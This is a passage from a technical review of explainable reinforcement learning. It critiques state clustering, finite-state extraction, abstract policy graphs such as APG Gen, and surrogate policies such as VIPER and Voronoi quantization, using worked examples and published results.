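The whole method has the same weakness. The analysts choose which features to code, which frames to show and what to call each cluster, and they can notice only patterns that one of their features picks out. If two features rise and fall together, a cluster that follows one will also seem to follow the other.

In Breakout, for example, the score rises as bricks disappear, and saliency maps led Zahavy and colleagues to believe that the network bases its value estimates partly on the digits of the score. A cluster that looks like "few bricks left" to a person could therefore reflect a high score instead. The difference matters because the second screen of Breakout looks like the first except for the score, and the agent plays it badly. Zahavy and colleagues propose training an agent that can't see the digits. Changing the digits in recorded frames would be a quicker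 way to check the labels.

In Pacman, the researchers found that the agent collected the four bonus bricks in a particular order and at very specific times, and concluded that it had learned a policy based on location. An agent that had memorised a sequence of moves would produce much the same pattern. The researchers' interpretations may still be right, and several are more plausible than the alternatives. But the researchers had also built the tool, and no one else labelled the clusters independently.

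### Letting an algorithm draw the clusters

In an extended version of the paper, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) automate much of this work. They build a simplified decision process whose states are clusters and whose actions are "skills" that take the agent from one cluster to another. They use recorded games to estimate how long each skill lasts, how much reward it brings and how often the agent chooses it.

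In a small maze, whether the clusters match the agent's skills depends on how the states are described. The agent walks to a ball and back along overlapping routes, so clustering by position mixes the outward and return journeys, and the clusters don't match the skills. The researchers fix this by reflecting every state after the agent reaches the ball into a mirror image of the maze, which separates the two routes. They could do this because they already knew what the agent was doing. In Atari games, they rely on the DQN's features to make such distinctions.

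For those games they cluster the map coordinates and value estimates that Baram and colleagues used, all on the same scale. Distortions in the map therefore carry over into the clusters, and a shift in value can also affect the clusters even if it does not change the agent's actions. They modify k-means to include the moments before and after each state, which makes it less likely to split a continuous stretch of play. They then build many models with different settings and choose one that scores low on four measures, for which lower is better.

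| Measure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Value error | how far the simplified model's values are from the DQN's |
| Inertia | how widely states are spread around their cluster's centre |
| Intensity factor | how often play leaves a cluster, compared with how often it stays |
| Entropy | how unpredictable the next cluster is |

The value error is the size of the difference relative to the size of the values:

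$$\text{error}=\frac{\lVert v-v_{\text{model}}\rVert}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here v lists the DQN's average value estimate in each cluster, and v_model lists the values that follow from the model's rewards and transitions. If the DQN's averages for two clusters are 10 and 5 and the model gives 9 and 6, the error is about 0.13. The two sets of values were very similar in the Atari games, which is evidence that the model describes the agent's predictions of future reward well. None of the four measures depends on whether a person can name the clusters.

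The researchers also tested whether the model could be used to warn an operator that a game was going badly. They built it from 100 games and compared the transitions in the best and worst of them. They then followed 60 new games and "ejected" a game once its transitions looked more like those of the worst games. The remaining games scored higher on average than all 60 did, by 36 per cent in Breakout, 20 per cent in Seaquest and 4.7 per cent in Pacman. This shows that the clusters carry information about failure. It doesn't show that a person could use them to prevent failure, because nobody took over the ejected games. A simple alarm based on a falling value estimate might also have worked as well.

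Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor (2016), in *Visualizing Dynamics*, draw the model as a graph over the t-SNE map. In the extended paper's graph for Breakout, each node is the average image of its cluster, and the numbers on the arrows are the probabilities of moving between clusters. The researchers found that the automatic clusters agreed with the ones they had drawn by hand. This gives the algorithm some support, although both sets of clusters came from the same kind of map. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, consider the original tool difficult for people who aren't experts in reinforcement learning. The later CAPS study tested lay users on the graph.

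### Small machines that are hard to read

Some agents have a memory, a list of numbers that a recurrent network carries from one step to the next. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, suspected that this memory often encodes a few discrete concepts. To expose them, they converted agents into finite-state machines, which have a fixed set of states, each with its own action, and a table that gives the next state for each pair of current state and observation.

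They first trained a small network to compress the agent's memory into a code of −1s, 0s and 1s, and to reconstruct the memory from that code. They trained another to do the same for the features of the screen. They then inserted both networks into the agent, so that all information passed through the codes, and retrained the combined network if it no longer behaved like the original. Each memory code that appeared during play became a state of the machine, and each screen code became an observation. A standard algorithm then merged as many states as it could without changing what the machine did.

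The researchers tried this on artificial tasks for which they knew the smallest correct machine, and in most cases they recovered it exactly. Nobody tested the readings of the Atari maps this way. In Pong, a machine with 373 states and 372 observations shrank to 3 states and 10 observations and still won with the maximum score of 21. In Breakout, the score fell from 773 to 423 at best, partly because the machine failed to press the fire button after clearing the first wall, a rare situation that the codes had not captured.

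Koul and colleagues say that their machines improve interpretability, and the machines do show how an agent uses its memory. In the small Pong machine, the current observation alone determines the next state, so the researchers concluded that the policy needs no memory. But they had not yet attempted a full analysis of what the states and observations mean.

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found this very hard to do. The merging algorithm combines states based only on logical equivalence, and it grouped situations that a person would keep apart. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, one state of the small machine covered both a frame with a ghost right beside the player and a frame with no ghost nearby. The researchers who built the machine couldn't explain this grouping, even though it accurately reflected how the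 machine worked.

The researchers returned to the large machines and hid every stretch in which the next state never depended on the observation. In Pong this left one decision point, at the start of each round, where the machine entered one of three loops. The frames that led to different loops were almost identical. The ball started in a slightly different place in odd and even rounds, and the network had learned a separate routine for each, for no strategic reason. The researchers then removed branches one at a time, keeping each removal if the score did not fall. They ended with a fixed sequence of moves that did not depend on the screen and still scored 21. The same procedure removed every decision point in all seven Atari games they studied, with no loss of score.

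So the small machine suggests that Pong can be played from the screen alone, while the pruned machine suggests that it can be played from memory alone. Both can be right because the researchers used a version of the game without randomness, in which the frame and the time can each be worked out from the other. The merging algorithm may also have biased the result towards the first reading. One of the large Pong machines had 383 states and 369 observations, or about 141,000 possible combinations, most of which can never have come up in play. The algorithm can treat those unused combinations in any way, which makes it easier to merge all the states that share an action.

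Pruning shows what a good score requires, which may differ from what the agent does. Danesh and colleagues compare the Pong agent to a driver who chooses between two equally good routes by checking whether the temperature is odd or even. The driver would do just as well without checking, but someone who wants to predict the route has to know about the check.

Tasks with some randomness gave mixed results. For CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, the pruned machine mostly switched between pushing left and pushing right according to the pole's speed and angle, which is easy to follow. For LunarLander, a spacecraft landing task, pruning left between 184 and 230 decision points, and the researchers found the machine hard to describe concisely.

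### Clustering sentences instead of states

*CODEX* (Mathes, Inman and colleagues, 2023) describes the game in words before clustering, so researchers don't have to name the clusters. The program fills in templates such as "The door is open" at each step, uses a language model to turn the sentences into lists of numbers, and clusters those lists. It then picks typical sentences from each cluster as a summary. In one episode of MiniGrid, a simple grid game with keys and doors, it reduced 145 sentences to 11, including those describing the agent picking up the key and reaching the goal.

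Anyone can read these summaries because people wrote the templates. But the clusters group similar sentences, and the policy may not treat the situations they describe alike. The researchers themselves judged whether the summaries were concise and informative.

Mathes and colleagues also clustered the internal states of the agent's world model, the part that predicts what will happen next, using an algorithm that can label points as noise instead of assigning them to a cluster. In the MiniGrid episode, the algorithm found three clusters, and the agent picked up the key and opened the door at the boundaries between them. In StarCraft II, a much more complex strategy game, it labelled every point in every episode as noise. The researchers suspect that clusters appeared in MiniGrid because it is simpler and they had trained its world model for longer.

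## Computer tests of policy graphs split by value

When Zahavy and his colleagues studied their Atari maps, people had to work out what the states in each cluster had in common. Topin and Veloso automated this step. Their method, APG Gen, groups states by action and learned value, describes each group by the features that define it, and makes the groups the nodes of an abstract policy graph. Because APG Gen splits groups by differences in V, it is useful for studying what value adds to an explanation.

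### How the program builds a graph

APG Gen needs a policy, its value function and a list of transitions. A transition records a state, the agent's action and the state that followed. The transitions can come from training, when the agent followed older policies, so APG Gen first discards those in which the current policy would act differently. It then sorts the rest by action.

Ideally, two states would share a node only if the agent is equally likely to take each action from then on, at every later step. Checking this directly takes too much computation, so Topin and Veloso use V as a stand-in. The program looks for differences in V within each group and tries to trace them to features with yes-or-no answers, such as "the agent has item 3". For each feature f in each group c, it calculates an *importance*:

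$$I_f(c)=\left|q_0-q_1\right|\sqrt{p_0\,p_1}$$

Here q₀ is the average V of the group's states where the answer is no, q₁ is the average where it is yes, and p₀ and p₁ are the shares of the group's states with each answer. The importance is 0 if every state in the group has the same answer or if q₀ equals q₁.

The program finds the highest importance in any group and splits that group into its "yes" and "no" states. It then recalculates the importances and repeats until none exceeds a threshold, ε. A feature can't split the same states twice, so the program examines each transition at most once per feature. In the worst case, the running time is proportional to the number of transitions times the square of the number of features.

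Each arrow's probability comes from counting transitions between groups. If 100 transitions start in one group and 30 of them end in another, the arrow from the first group to the second gets a probability of 0.3. Transitions that finish the task lead to a special end node.

The splits also describe the nodes. In a graph for a task with eight items, one node contains exactly the states in which the agent has items 2 and 3. In those states the agent always makes item 1, which requires both items, so an operator could check the node against the rules of the task. Topin and Veloso also expect people to use the graphs to follow common routes, look for loops and confirm that the agent ignores certain features.

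Other policy graphs don't use V. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) describes a common approach in which people write the yes-or-no statements and the program counts how often the agent moves between combinations of answers. Ten statements can produce up to 1,024 combinations. APG Gen can use fewer nodes because it uses V to drop statements that make no difference in a given group. *TripleTree* (2020) also uses V, but it doesn't sort by action first. Each split in its tree is a compromise between predicting the agent's action, its value and how the state will change.

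### A factory with four items

Topin and Veloso tested APG Gen on PrereqWorld, an artificial manufacturing task. The agent must make a particular item, which may need other items as parts, and it can hold only one of each item at a time. Making an item usually uses up its parts. In their four-item example, the goal is item 1, which needs items 3 and 4. Item 2 needs the same two parts but isn't needed for the goal. Item 3 needs item 4, and item 4 needs no parts.

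Every step earns a reward of −1 except the one that completes item 1, which earns 0, and there is no discounting. An agent that starts with nothing should make item 4, then item 3, then item 4 again (because making item 3 uses up the first item 4), and finally item 1. There are eight unfinished states, and each row of the table covers two of them, one with item 2 and one without.

| Items the agent has, apart from item 2 | V | Best action |
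|---|---|---|
| none | −3 | make item 4 |
| item 4 | −2 | make item 3 |
| item 3 | −1 | make item 4 |
| items 3 and 4 | 0 | make item 1 |

Topin and Veloso give the rules of this task but don't work through the grouping. The calculation below applies their formula by hand, counting all eight states equally.

Sorting by action produces three groups. "Make item 4" has four states, with values −3, −1, −3 and −1, and the other two groups have two states each. In the "make item 4" group, the average value is −3 without item 3 and −1 with it, and half of the states have it. The importance of item 3 is therefore

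$$|-3-(-1)|\times\sqrt{0.5\times0.5}=2\times0.5=1$$

Item 2 has an importance of 0, because the average is −2 with or without it. Items 1 and 4 also have an importance of 0, because no state in the group has either. In each of the other two groups, both states have the same value, so neither group needs splitting.

The result depends on the threshold. Topin and Veloso set it to the smallest difference in Q between the best action and the second-best, which in PrereqWorld is 1, the penalty for a wasted step. Their program splits a group only if an importance is greater than the threshold. The "make item 4" group stays whole because the importance there is exactly 1. Any smaller threshold would split it by whether the agent has item 3.

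With the smaller threshold, the graph is a chain in which the agent makes item 4, item 3, item 4 again, and item 1, then finishes. Each transition has a probability of 1. With a threshold of 1, half of the transitions from "make item 4" lead to "make item 3" and half to "make item 1".

| Step | What the agent does | Prediction with the group split | Prediction with the group whole |
|---|---|---|---|
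| 1 | make item 4 | make item 4 | make item 4 |
| 2 | make item 3 | make item 3 | make item 3 (50%) or item 1 (50%) |
| 3 | make item 4 | make item 4 | make item 4 (50%) or already finished (50%) |
| 4 | make item 1 | make item 1 | make item 3 (25%), make item 1 (25%) or already finished (50%) |

The coarser graph gives the correct action for every state, so its fidelity is 100 per cent, but it assigns a probability of only 25 per cent to the agent's actual sequence of four actions. It also contains a loop from "make item 4" to "make item 3" and back. The arrows give the agent a 25 per cent chance of making item 3 twice, which it never does. Someone who followed Topin and Veloso's suggestion to check the graph for loops would find a fault that the agent doesn't have.

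*Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that merging states can destroy the Markov property, which holds in the original task and means that the current state is enough to determine the chances of what comes next. After merging, the next step may also depend on how the agent arrived. For example, an agent that reaches "make item 4" from "make item 3" always has item 3 and always makes item 1 next, but the coarser graph doesn't record this. Topin and Veloso knowingly assume that the current node is enough and accept some error.

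In terms of Li, Walsh and Littman's rules, a threshold of 1 produces the same-action grouping here, and a smaller threshold produces the same-action-and-value grouping. Including value adds only one node in this task, but without that node the graph isn't a reliable guide to the agent's plan.

The published results look more like the finer graph. Every arrow in the eight-item example has a probability of 1, and Topin and Veloso report that predictions were consistently correct in tasks that involved no chance. These results are hard to reconcile with a strict threshold of 1. Splitting groups only at an importance of exactly 1 would fix the four-item task, but not a simpler one in which item 1 needs items 2 and 3 and neither needs any parts. If the agent makes item 2 first whenever it lacks both, the importance of item 3 in the "make item 2" group is only 0.5, and the graph again can't show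 what comes next. Perhaps the program used a lower threshold in practice.

### What the importance score can miss

Topin and Veloso took their importance measure from *The Feature Importance Ranking Measure* (2009), in which Zien, Krämer and colleagues interpret it as the change in value over one standard deviation of the feature. Topin and Veloso overstate it by describing it as the expected change in value when a feature switches from no to yes. The square root in the formula is never more than 0.5, so importance is at most half the difference between the two averages. In the "make item 4" group, having item 3 raises the average value by 2, but the importance is 1.

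The gap is wider for rare features. If only 1 per cent of a group's states have a feature, the square root is about 0.1, and the feature can change the average value by 10 (ten extra steps in PrereqWorld) before its importance reaches 1. A node could therefore hide a rare situation that goes much worse than the others, and an operator may especially want to know about that situation.

The program can also miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose a robot delivers a parcel to a bin and earns 10 if their colours match and 0 if they don't. The features are "the parcel is red" and "the bin is red", all four combinations are equally common, and delivering is the robot's only action. The average value is 5 whether or not the parcel is red, and 5 whether or not the bin is red. Both features therefore have an importance of 0, and the group stays whole at any threshold, although it mixes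 states worth 10 with states worth 0. Equal averages thus aren't enough to establish Topin and Veloso's claim that the agent treats all states in a group alike if no feature is important in it.

A shift in value that doesn't affect the agent's choices can cause the opposite problem. Suppose the designer of the four-item task adds 3 to the reward for every action the agent takes while it has item 2, and subtracts 3 whenever a step leaves it in an unfinished state with item 2. As in the earlier example of adding a constant to one state, the best policy and the differences between actions stay the same, so the threshold is still 1. But V rises by 3 in all four states with item 2.

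In each of the three groups, item 2 now has an importance of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, so the program splits all three by whether the agent has it. The importance of item 3 is still 1, so the program doesn't split by item 3. The resulting graph has six nodes instead of three, all defined partly by an item that never affects what the agent does, and it still doesn't show when the agent will make item 1. The graph correctly shows that the agent expects more reward when it has item 2, but a person could easily conclude that item 2 is part of its plan.

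High importance also doesn't show that the agent uses a feature. Zien and colleagues' measure is designed to account for correlations between features, so it can give a high score to a feature the model never uses. If two features nearly always appear together, both will seem important even if the agent responds to only one. Topin and Veloso say the agent is "oblivious" to features that don't define a node, but the splits show only that the program didn't need those features to account for the average values.

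### Tests on randomly generated tasks

For each data point in their results, Topin and Veloso generated 100 PrereqWorld tasks with random requirements. They tested whether APG Gen could identify the important features from incomplete data, whether its graphs could predict later actions, and how large the graphs would become.

To answer the first question, Topin and Veloso used tasks with 15 items, which have 32,768 states, half of them unfinished. They gave the program transitions from only some of the unfinished states and tested whether it could identify which features mattered in each of 1,000 states. With transitions from 10 per cent of the states, the program correctly classified more than 93 per cent of features as important or unimportant. With 80 per cent of the states, it classified 98.7 per cent correctly, both in tasks with chance and in tasks without it. They attribute the remaining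 errors to the program always making the best-looking split first, which can lead to a poor order of splits.

These figures are good evidence that the program finds real patterns instead of storing each state separately. They are less impressive for whole explanations, because each state has 15 features. At 93 per cent, a description contains about one mistake on average, and at 98.7 per cent there is about one mistake in every five descriptions. Topin and Veloso also don't compare these figures with a simple guess. If only three of the 15 features mattered in a typical state, for example, calling every feature unimportant would be right 80 per cent of the time.

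The prediction test again used tasks with 15 items, with transitions from half of the unfinished states. Topin and Veloso used the graph to calculate how likely each action was a given number of steps ahead, and compared the results with the true probabilities. This test is more demanding than ordinary fidelity because predictions of later actions also depend on the graph's arrows. The current action is correct by design for every state in the data, since APG Gen starts by sorting states by action.

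In tasks with chance, making an item doesn't always use up its parts. Predictions for these tasks became steadily less accurate as the number of steps grew, with no sudden drop. Topin and Veloso conclude that it is reasonable to assume the current node is enough to predict the next one. This seems fair for PrereqWorld, and measuring how much accuracy is lost by making the assumption is a real strength of the paper. Still, an average over many tasks can hide nodes as ambiguous as "make item 4".

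### Why the graphs stayed small

The third test supports the claim of interpretability most directly. Topin and Veloso increased the number of items from 5 to 30, which raised the number of states from 32 to 1,073,741,824. The number of nodes in the graph grew more slowly than the number of items. They infer that a graph's size depends more on how many actions the agent needs to finish than on how many states exist.

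They had also limited the number of actions so that the tasks could be solved in a reasonable time, accepting only tasks that took about two steps per item on average, to within 10 per cent. A five-item task therefore took around 10 steps and a 30-item task around 60. If the size of a graph grows with the length of the plan, this limit kept the graphs fairly small.

This rule excludes PrereqWorld tasks in which each item needs all the items with higher numbers and uses them up. With four items, the agent takes eight steps from an empty start (4, 3, 4, 2, 4, 3, 4, 1) and passes through all eight unfinished states. Each state has a different value, so a graph that separated states by value would need eight nodes and would simplify nothing. With 30 items, it would need more than 500 million. Few practical tasks are likely to be this extreme, but the example shows that the size of the graph depends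 on the task's structure as much as on the method.

The amount of data also grew large. The program received transitions from half of the unfinished states, about 268 million in the largest task. This doesn't affect readers, who see only the graph, but it limits the method's use for agents that can visit only a tiny fraction of their states.

Abstract policy graphs built with other methods for other tasks can be much larger. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) adapted a different method to teams of agents, and its graphs for the largest tasks had 265 to 1,274 nodes.

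### A task that suits the method

PrereqWorld is an easy test for APG Gen in several ways. The method is meant for learned value functions, but Topin and Veloso calculated the values with value iteration, which uses the full rules of the task, and ran it until the values stopped changing. The tests therefore used perfect policies and exact values, with no neural network.

A network's estimates are usually a little wrong. If a network overestimates V whenever a certain item is present, APG Gen may treat that item as important even if the agent acts the same way without it. The tests also can't show whether a graph would reveal an agent's mistakes, because the agents didn't make any.

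The features were also ideal, because PrereqWorld describes every state by which items the agent has, and anyone can understand such yes-or-no statements. An Atari screen doesn't provide features like these. Topin and Veloso suggest converting other inputs into yes-or-no features for the grouping, while the agent continues to use the original inputs. The algorithm can work with these new features, but people can understand the nodes only if they understand the features. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues warn that automatically produced statements may not be explainable themselves, and give the example of "sugar high" and "sugar low" separated by an arbitrary cut-off. Milani and colleagues, including Topin and Veloso, later named yes-or-no features as an assumption that future work could relax.

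The reward also suits the method. Every step except the last subtracts 1 from the total reward, so V depends only on the number of steps remaining before the final one. Two states with the same best action and the same number of steps to go are often at the same stage of the same plan. In a game such as CoinRun, by contrast, a safe place far from the coin can have the same value as a dangerous place beside it, as the earlier example showed. PrereqWorld has no dangers and only one goal, so it hardly tests whether value separates situations people would want to distinguish.

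### Trained agents and human readers

McCalmon, Le and colleagues (2022) later tested APG Gen on trained networks in *CAPS*, comparing it with their own method in five standard tasks. They ran each agent for about 2,000 steps and averaged the fidelity of ten graphs per method. APG Gen did better than their method in only one task. In an extended account, *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*, Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023) identify that task as Cliffworld, a simple grid with a cliff. They explain that the agent behaves so regularly there that APG Gen can memorise which action goes with which state.

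The comparison isn't entirely fair to APG Gen, which Topin and Veloso designed for agents that always act the same way in the same state. The researchers collected the data from agents trained with PPO, an algorithm whose policies choose actions partly at random. But many trained agents behave this way, so the lower fidelity matters in practice. McCalmone and colleagues also object that the nodes have no labels in ordinary language, which makes the graph hard to interpret beyond its shape. APG Gen does record the features that define each node, but a list of feature values is a useful label only if the reader understands the features.

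Topin and Veloso didn't test any of their graphs with people. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* says human experiments are needed to find out how effective the graphs are. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues argue that an explanation's reliability and interpretability tend to conflict.

In the four-item task, the more accurate graph is also easier to follow, since a chain of four actions is simpler than a loop with probabilities. But this judgement is based on one tiny graph and may not hold for a graph with dozens of nodes. Topin and Veloso wrote in 2019 that they were conducting a user study to compare ways of presenting the graphs. When McCalmone and colleagues showed lay users APG Gen's graph of an agent driving a car up a hill, hardly any could find the node that matched the scene in front of them.

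## Computer tests of other groupings: accuracy against size

APG Gen first sorts states by action, so Topin and Veloso's graphs are rarely wrong about the agent's current action. Researchers who group states in other ways have to check how well their groups match the agent's behaviour. They usually give each group a simple rule, use the rules to play in place of the agent, and compare the results. These tests are easy to run and need no participants, and one of them bears directly on whether value is a good basis for grouping.

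### What the tests measure

The rule for a group can be a single action, such as "push left", or a short formula that calculates an action from the state. Together the rules form a *surrogate*, a simple policy that stands in for the agent's. Researchers measure the surrogate's fidelity, reward and size. Size may be the number of groups, rules or branches. A larger surrogate can more easily achieve high fidelity and reward, so neither result means much without the size.

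Some agents choose quantities, such as the force of a motor, and a simple rule will almost never match these exactly, so researchers measure how far the rule's action is from the agent's. *ORCAID* (2026), a method for such agents, separately reports the average squared difference, the share of the agent's reward that the rules earn, and the size of the model.

Separate results are necessary because a surrogate can have high fidelity and still play badly. In Flappy Bird, the agent guides a bird through gaps between pipes by either flapping or doing nothing at each step. Suppose it flaps on one step in 20. The rule "never flap" then has a fidelity of 95 per cent, but the bird soon crashes. A rule that always flaps one step late differs from the agent on two steps in every 20, so its fidelity is only 90 per cent, but the bird might get through.

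Real surrogates show the same mismatch. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, one surrogate for Ms. Pac-Man agreed with its agent 82.9 per cent of the time but scored poorly. Another, for the Atari game RoadRunner, agreed only 54.7 per cent of the time but scored slightly more than its agent. Despite its score, the RoadRunner surrogate is a poor explanation of the agent, because someone who relied on it would mispredict nearly half of the agent's actions. Some of those errors may not matter, since RoadRunner has 18 actions and several may have the same effect at a given moment.

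Fidelity also depends on which states the researchers use. They often use states from the agent's own games. Qian and colleagues, for example, fit their rules to 1,000 episodes of play. But a surrogate that makes one mistake may reach a state that the agent never reaches, where nobody has checked the surrogate's rules.

### Weighting mistakes by their cost

A learned value function can show which mistakes matter. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, use one to turn a trained agent into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. If the surrogate's policy is π̂, its choice in state s costs

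$$\ell(s)=V(s)-Q(s,\hat\pi(s))$$

In the earlier example with four states, going left in s2 loses 6 in value, while going right in s4 loses 0.2. Adding a constant to every Q-value in a state leaves the loss unchanged, so using values this way avoids the main problem with clustering states by V.

Bastani and colleagues prove that the average of these losses over the states the surrogate visits, multiplied by the number of steps, equals the difference between the agent's total reward and the surrogate's. Ranking surrogates by how often they disagree with the agent can reverse their order by reward. In their example, a game lasts T steps and the agent earns T points. A surrogate that always goes left disagrees with the agent only a few times, however long the game is, but earns nothing. One that always goes right disagrees far more often but falls less than one point short of the maximum.

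Their algorithm, VIPER, lets the current tree play, records what the agent would have done in the states the tree reaches, and trains a new tree on all the data so far. Training on these states also deals with the problem of unfamiliar states. VIPER picks training examples in proportion to how much value would be lost in each state by taking the worst action instead of the best. If the four states were equally common, s1 and s2 would each make up 39 per cent of the examples, s3 20 per cent and s4 about 1 per cent.

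The resulting trees played perfectly in a version of Pong that gives the positions of the ball and paddle instead of pixels. They had fewer than 1,000 nodes, about a tenth as many as trees trained without the weighting. Bastani and colleagues wanted small trees so that a computer could prove things about them. They used a program to find a case in which one tree lost a toy version of Pong, and showed that a slightly longer paddle would fix the problem. Several hundred nodes is a lot for a person to read, even though it is few for such a program.

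Later tests give weaker evidence that the weighting helps trees small enough for people to read. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) compares VIPER with a similar method that weights all mistakes equally. In CartPole, trees eight levels deep averaged 480 points out of 500 with the weighting and 476 without it. According to the same paper, VIPER's original perfect score in CartPole came from an easier version with 200 steps.

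*So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) applies the idea to a linear surrogate, using the *advantage*, Q(s,a) − V(s), which is the cost with its sign reversed. These methods use values to help decide where the surrogate must be accurate, not to define groups that a person has to interpret.

### Regions placed by the critic

Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026), in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, use values to decide where a surrogate needs more rules. Their agents have a critic, a network that estimates Q(s,a). The surrogate divides the states into regions, each with a centre and a linear rule, and every state follows the rule of its nearest centre. A map of such regions is a Voronoi diagram. The algorithm works like this:

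1. Record 100 episodes of the agent's play. Start with one region, centred on the first recorded state, and fit a linear rule to the agent's actions.
2. In each region, find the states that are farther than a set distance from the centre. Calculate the rule's action in each of them and use the critic to estimate its Q-value.
3. Keep the states with the lowest Q-values (between 50 and 80 per cent of them, depending on the task). Cluster these with k-means and use the cluster centres as centres of new regions, up to a limit.
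4. Reassign every state to its nearest centre, refit the rules and repeat.

Step 3 ranks states by the Q-value of the rule's action, without subtracting it from the Q-value of the agent's own choice, so the ranking doesn't measure "how much worse" the rule's actions are, as Deproost and colleagues say the critic does. Suppose a rule's action is "left" in all four example states, with Q-values of 10 in s1, 4 in s2, 5 in s3 and 10 in s4. The lowest half consists of s2, where the rule is badly wrong, and s3, where it is right. The algorithm can therefore add regions where even the agent's own action has a low Q-value, although the existing rule already copies the agent perfectly there. Ranking states by Bastani and colleagues' cost would pick out only s2.

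The researchers tested the method on four control tasks, with 20 runs each, and compared it with a version that places new centres at random.

| Task | Agent's reward | Reward with critic | Regions with critic | Reward at random | Regions at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleGoal | 15.2 | 13.5 | 3.6 | 13.4 | 6.4 |
| Mountain Car | 93.7 | 90.8 | 5.8 | 91.9 | 14.4 |
| Lunar Lander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 55.9 | 160.8 | 152.0 |
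| Bipedal Walker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 116.7 | 195.1 | 363.8 |

The surrogate kept 89 per cent of the agent's reward in SimpleGoal (a small navigation task), 97 per cent in Mountain Car, 96 per cent in Lunar Lander and 72 per cent in Bipedal Walker. It used about a third to just over half as many regions as the random version. Bipedal Walker gives the clearest evidence for using the critic, because the surrogate earned more reward there than the random version with far fewer regions. In Mountain Car and Lunar Lander, the random version earned slightly more but used many more regions, so a comparison with equal numbers of regions would have been fairer.

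These results are about reward, so they don't show how closely the rules copy the agent's actions. There is also more to read than the number of regions suggests. A Lunar Lander state has eight numbers and an action has two, so each linear rule has 18 coefficients, and 56 rules have about 1,000. Bipedal Walker has 24 numbers per state and four per action, and its rules have over 11,000 coefficients in total.

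The method looks much better in a Mountain Car run that produced only three rules. The car is too weak to drive straight up the hill on the right, so it has to back up the left slope first to gain speed. In the valley, the rule for the force is

$$F=-1.846x+39.945v-1.567$$

where x is the position and v the speed. At x = −0.5, a stationary car gets a force of −0.64, which pushes it left. If it is already moving right at 0.03, the force is +0.55 and pushes it further right. High on the left slope the second rule pushes the car right, and on the right slope the third applies a constant force of 1 to the right. Most people could follow this with some help.

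The boundaries are harder to interpret, and Deproost and colleagues acknowledge that they may be too complex to give any insight. In this run, the regions were nearly parallel strips, one after another along the road. This may be due more to the units than to the agent. Positions in Mountain Car span a range of 1.8 and speeds only 0.14, so position dominates the distance to each centre unless the values are rescaled.

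### What the silhouette score can show

K-means needs to know how many clusters to make, and Deproost and colleagues choose the number with the *silhouette score*. For each state x, the score is

$$s(x)=\frac{b(x)-a(x)}{\max\{a(x),\,b(x)\}}$$

Here a(x) is the average distance from x to the other members of its cluster, and b(x) is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score is close to 1 if x is much nearer to its own cluster than to the other, about 0 if it lies between the two, and negative if it is nearer to the other. The algorithm tries several values of k and keeps the one with the highest average score.

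The corridor agent from the first section has six values, two each of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. With two clusters, splitting off the two squares next to the coin gives an average score of 0.69, while splitting off the two farthest squares gives 0.64. Three clusters give a perfect average of 1 because the values within each cluster are identical, but these same three pairs gave a fidelity of only 50 per cent.

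A fairly high score doesn't show that the data contain clusters, since the average score is about 0.63 when k-means cuts evenly spread values in half. The score is also undefined for a single cluster, so Deproost and colleagues' search starts at two clusters and can't return one group containing all the states.

### Trees that copy the values themselves

Some older methods try to reproduce the agent's value function. In *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees*, Liu, Schulte and colleagues (2018) train a separate tree for each action to copy a DQN's Q-values. Each tree splits states into final groups, called leaves, so that Q-values vary as little as possible within a leaf. Each leaf has a linear formula for Q. Saulières also describes Q-BSP forests, which have one tree per action. Both methods come closer than most to grouping states by Q directly.

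Liu and colleagues compared their trees, called LMUTs, with several standard kinds. In the version of Mountain Car they used, the agent loses a point per step and the game stops after 200 steps. The DQN averaged −126.4.

| Copy of the DQN | Average error in Q | Leaves | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| M5 tree with linear formulas | 0.183 | 240 | −178.7 |
| M5 tree with constants | 0.265 | 780 | −200.0 |
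| CART tree | 0.284 | 1,772 | −157.2 |
| LMUT | 0.467 | 621 | −154.6 |

The LMUT has the largest error of the four methods but earns the most reward. The M5 tree with constants copies Q more accurately than the CART tree, but its car never reaches the top. Liu and colleagues attribute this mismatch between error and reward to the training data, which included many poor choices from early in the DQN's training. The other methods fitted all the data equally, while the LMUT fitted later play more closely.

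The average error in Q is also a poor measure of whether the agent's choice of action will change. A large error doesn't change the choice if it is the same for every action in a state. But in s4, where the values are 10 and 9.8, lowering the first by 0.15 and raising the second by 0.15 reverses the choice.

The researchers present extracted rules as evidence that the trees are interpretable. For example, when the car is moving slowly on the left slope, "push right" has the highest average Q-value, −29.4, which makes sense because the car can then gain speed downhill. The Flappy Bird tree splits on individual pixels, which are much harder to read as rules, so the researchers highlight the most influential pixels on the screen. Saulières describes a related kind of tree as interpretable "to the extent of the size of the tree", a qualification that matters for models with hundreds of leaves.

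Users of *TripleTree* can set how much actions, values and changes of state each influence the splits. The method estimates values from recorded rewards, so it doesn't need access to the agent's network. Its designers tested it on a simulated vehicle that accelerates left or right on a road between two walls. With 200 leaves and equal weights, the tree predicted actions about as well as one that used only actions, but it predicted values noticeably less well than one that used only values. In smaller trees, with 50 to 100 leaves, equal weights also made predictions of actions somewhat less accurate.

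Including value makes an explanation larger or less accurate about what the agent does, because value often changes a great deal across an area where the agent always does the same thing. A split that separates high from low values there uses up a leaf without improving the prediction of actions.

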